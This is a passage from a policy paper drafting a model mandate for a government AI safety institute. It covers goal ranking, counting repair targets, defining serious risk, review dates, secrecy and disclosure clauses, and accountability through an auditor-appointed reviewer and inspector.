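| Secret results | Evaluative, for work the public cannot see | Which details are dangerous | Staff combine ten findings into one |

#### Purpose and goals

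The purpose describes what the institute does and who should benefit, and avoids impossible promises, such as preventing all harm. It is broad enough to cover AI agents, or whatever replaces them.

The mandate ranks warnings first because nobody else in government is likely to give them. This ranking would have settled a conflict the UK institute faced in 2026, when it had reasons both to stay on good terms with companies and to alert ministers. A director who kept quiet about a serious danger to protect access to the next model would be breaking a clear rule. Publishing methods ranks last, so a director short of staff could defend delaying it.

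Setting aside a fifth of the budget for free research applies ARIA's tolerance of failure only to work where failure does little harm. Managers might be tempted to move ordinary costs into this part of the budget, so the accounts should list each project. The easiest way to discourage pointless warnings is to require a probability and a date for each one.

Under the scoring procedure, the three goals would get 0 for priority ambiguity but still 1.00 for evaluative ambiguity, because the goals themselves contain no numbers or dates. The omission is deliberate, since a target in a statute could be out of date before parliament found time to amend it.

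#### Targets and explanations

Suppose that in 2028 the institute sets a target for its second goal, that developers will repair 75% of serious weaknesses within 90 days of the institute reporting them. It reports 40 weaknesses. By the deadline it has confirmed 26 repairs and found that eight weaknesses remain. It cannot check the other six because a foreign government has blocked its access to the models.

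The reported repair rate would miss the target if the institute counted only confirmed repairs (26 out of 40, or 65%). It would meet the target if the institute left out the six it could not check (26 out of 34, or 76%) or assumed that developers had repaired them (32 out of 40, or 80%).

The institute should publish the 65% as its result and report the blocked access and the 76% in the explanation. A committee could then see that the blockage accounts for the shortfall, and ask what the institute did to restore access. If the institute could choose its method after seeing the results, it would have a strong incentive to pick the one that gives 80%. The target should therefore state in advance how to count weaknesses that nobody can check.

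A new institute may not know which targets are sensible. Jung warned against specifying goals too early, so the institute's first targets could be to measure current figures by a set date. Managers could try to extend this period, but one year is long enough.

The definition of "serious" needs similar care. The Great American draft precisely defines catastrophic risk as starting at 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is easier to apply after an event than before it, and it leaves out smaller harms that ministers would want to hear about. Under the model mandate, the institute chooses its own definition and might narrow it after missing an event. A reviewer should therefore judge each event by the definition in force on the day it happened.

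#### Review and secrecy

The draft has a review date but no expiry date. An expiry date forces legislators to decide, as in H.R. 9363, but a parliament can miss a deadline for reasons unrelated to the institute's work, such as an election or a budget dispute. A government that wants both dates could set the expiry a year after the review to give legislators time to read it. Either way, the reviewer should look at every year since 2027 and give the last one no extra weight, so that managers gain little from a good final year.

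The national auditor appoints the reviewer but does not carry out the review, because auditors in Britain and some other countries may not question the merits of a policy. The reviewer may do so, and could conclude, for example, that the institute met all its goals but that the goals were wrong.

The secrecy clause adapts a rule in Obernolte and Trahan's Great American draft, which would let AI developers black out parts of their safety reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Developers would have to describe and justify what they removed, and keep the removed material for five years. The same rule would work for a government institute, with an inspector added because an institute is unlikely to be honest about a mistake that only it can see. The inspector should also set the rules for counting findings, so that staff can't merge several into one.

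Some companies might refuse to cooperate with an institute that can disclose a refusal. The disclosure clause is the one most likely to reduce the institute's access, and a government that relies on voluntary access would have to decide whether it is worth the risk. It could soften the clause by publishing only the total number of refusals each year and giving the companies' names to the inspector.

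A government without time to pass a bill could issue the same six clauses as a minister's letter to the institute and put a copy before parliament. The next minister could withdraw the letter without having to explain why. But anyone could compare it with any replacement, and the auditor could agree to appoint the reviewer and the inspector without waiting for a law.
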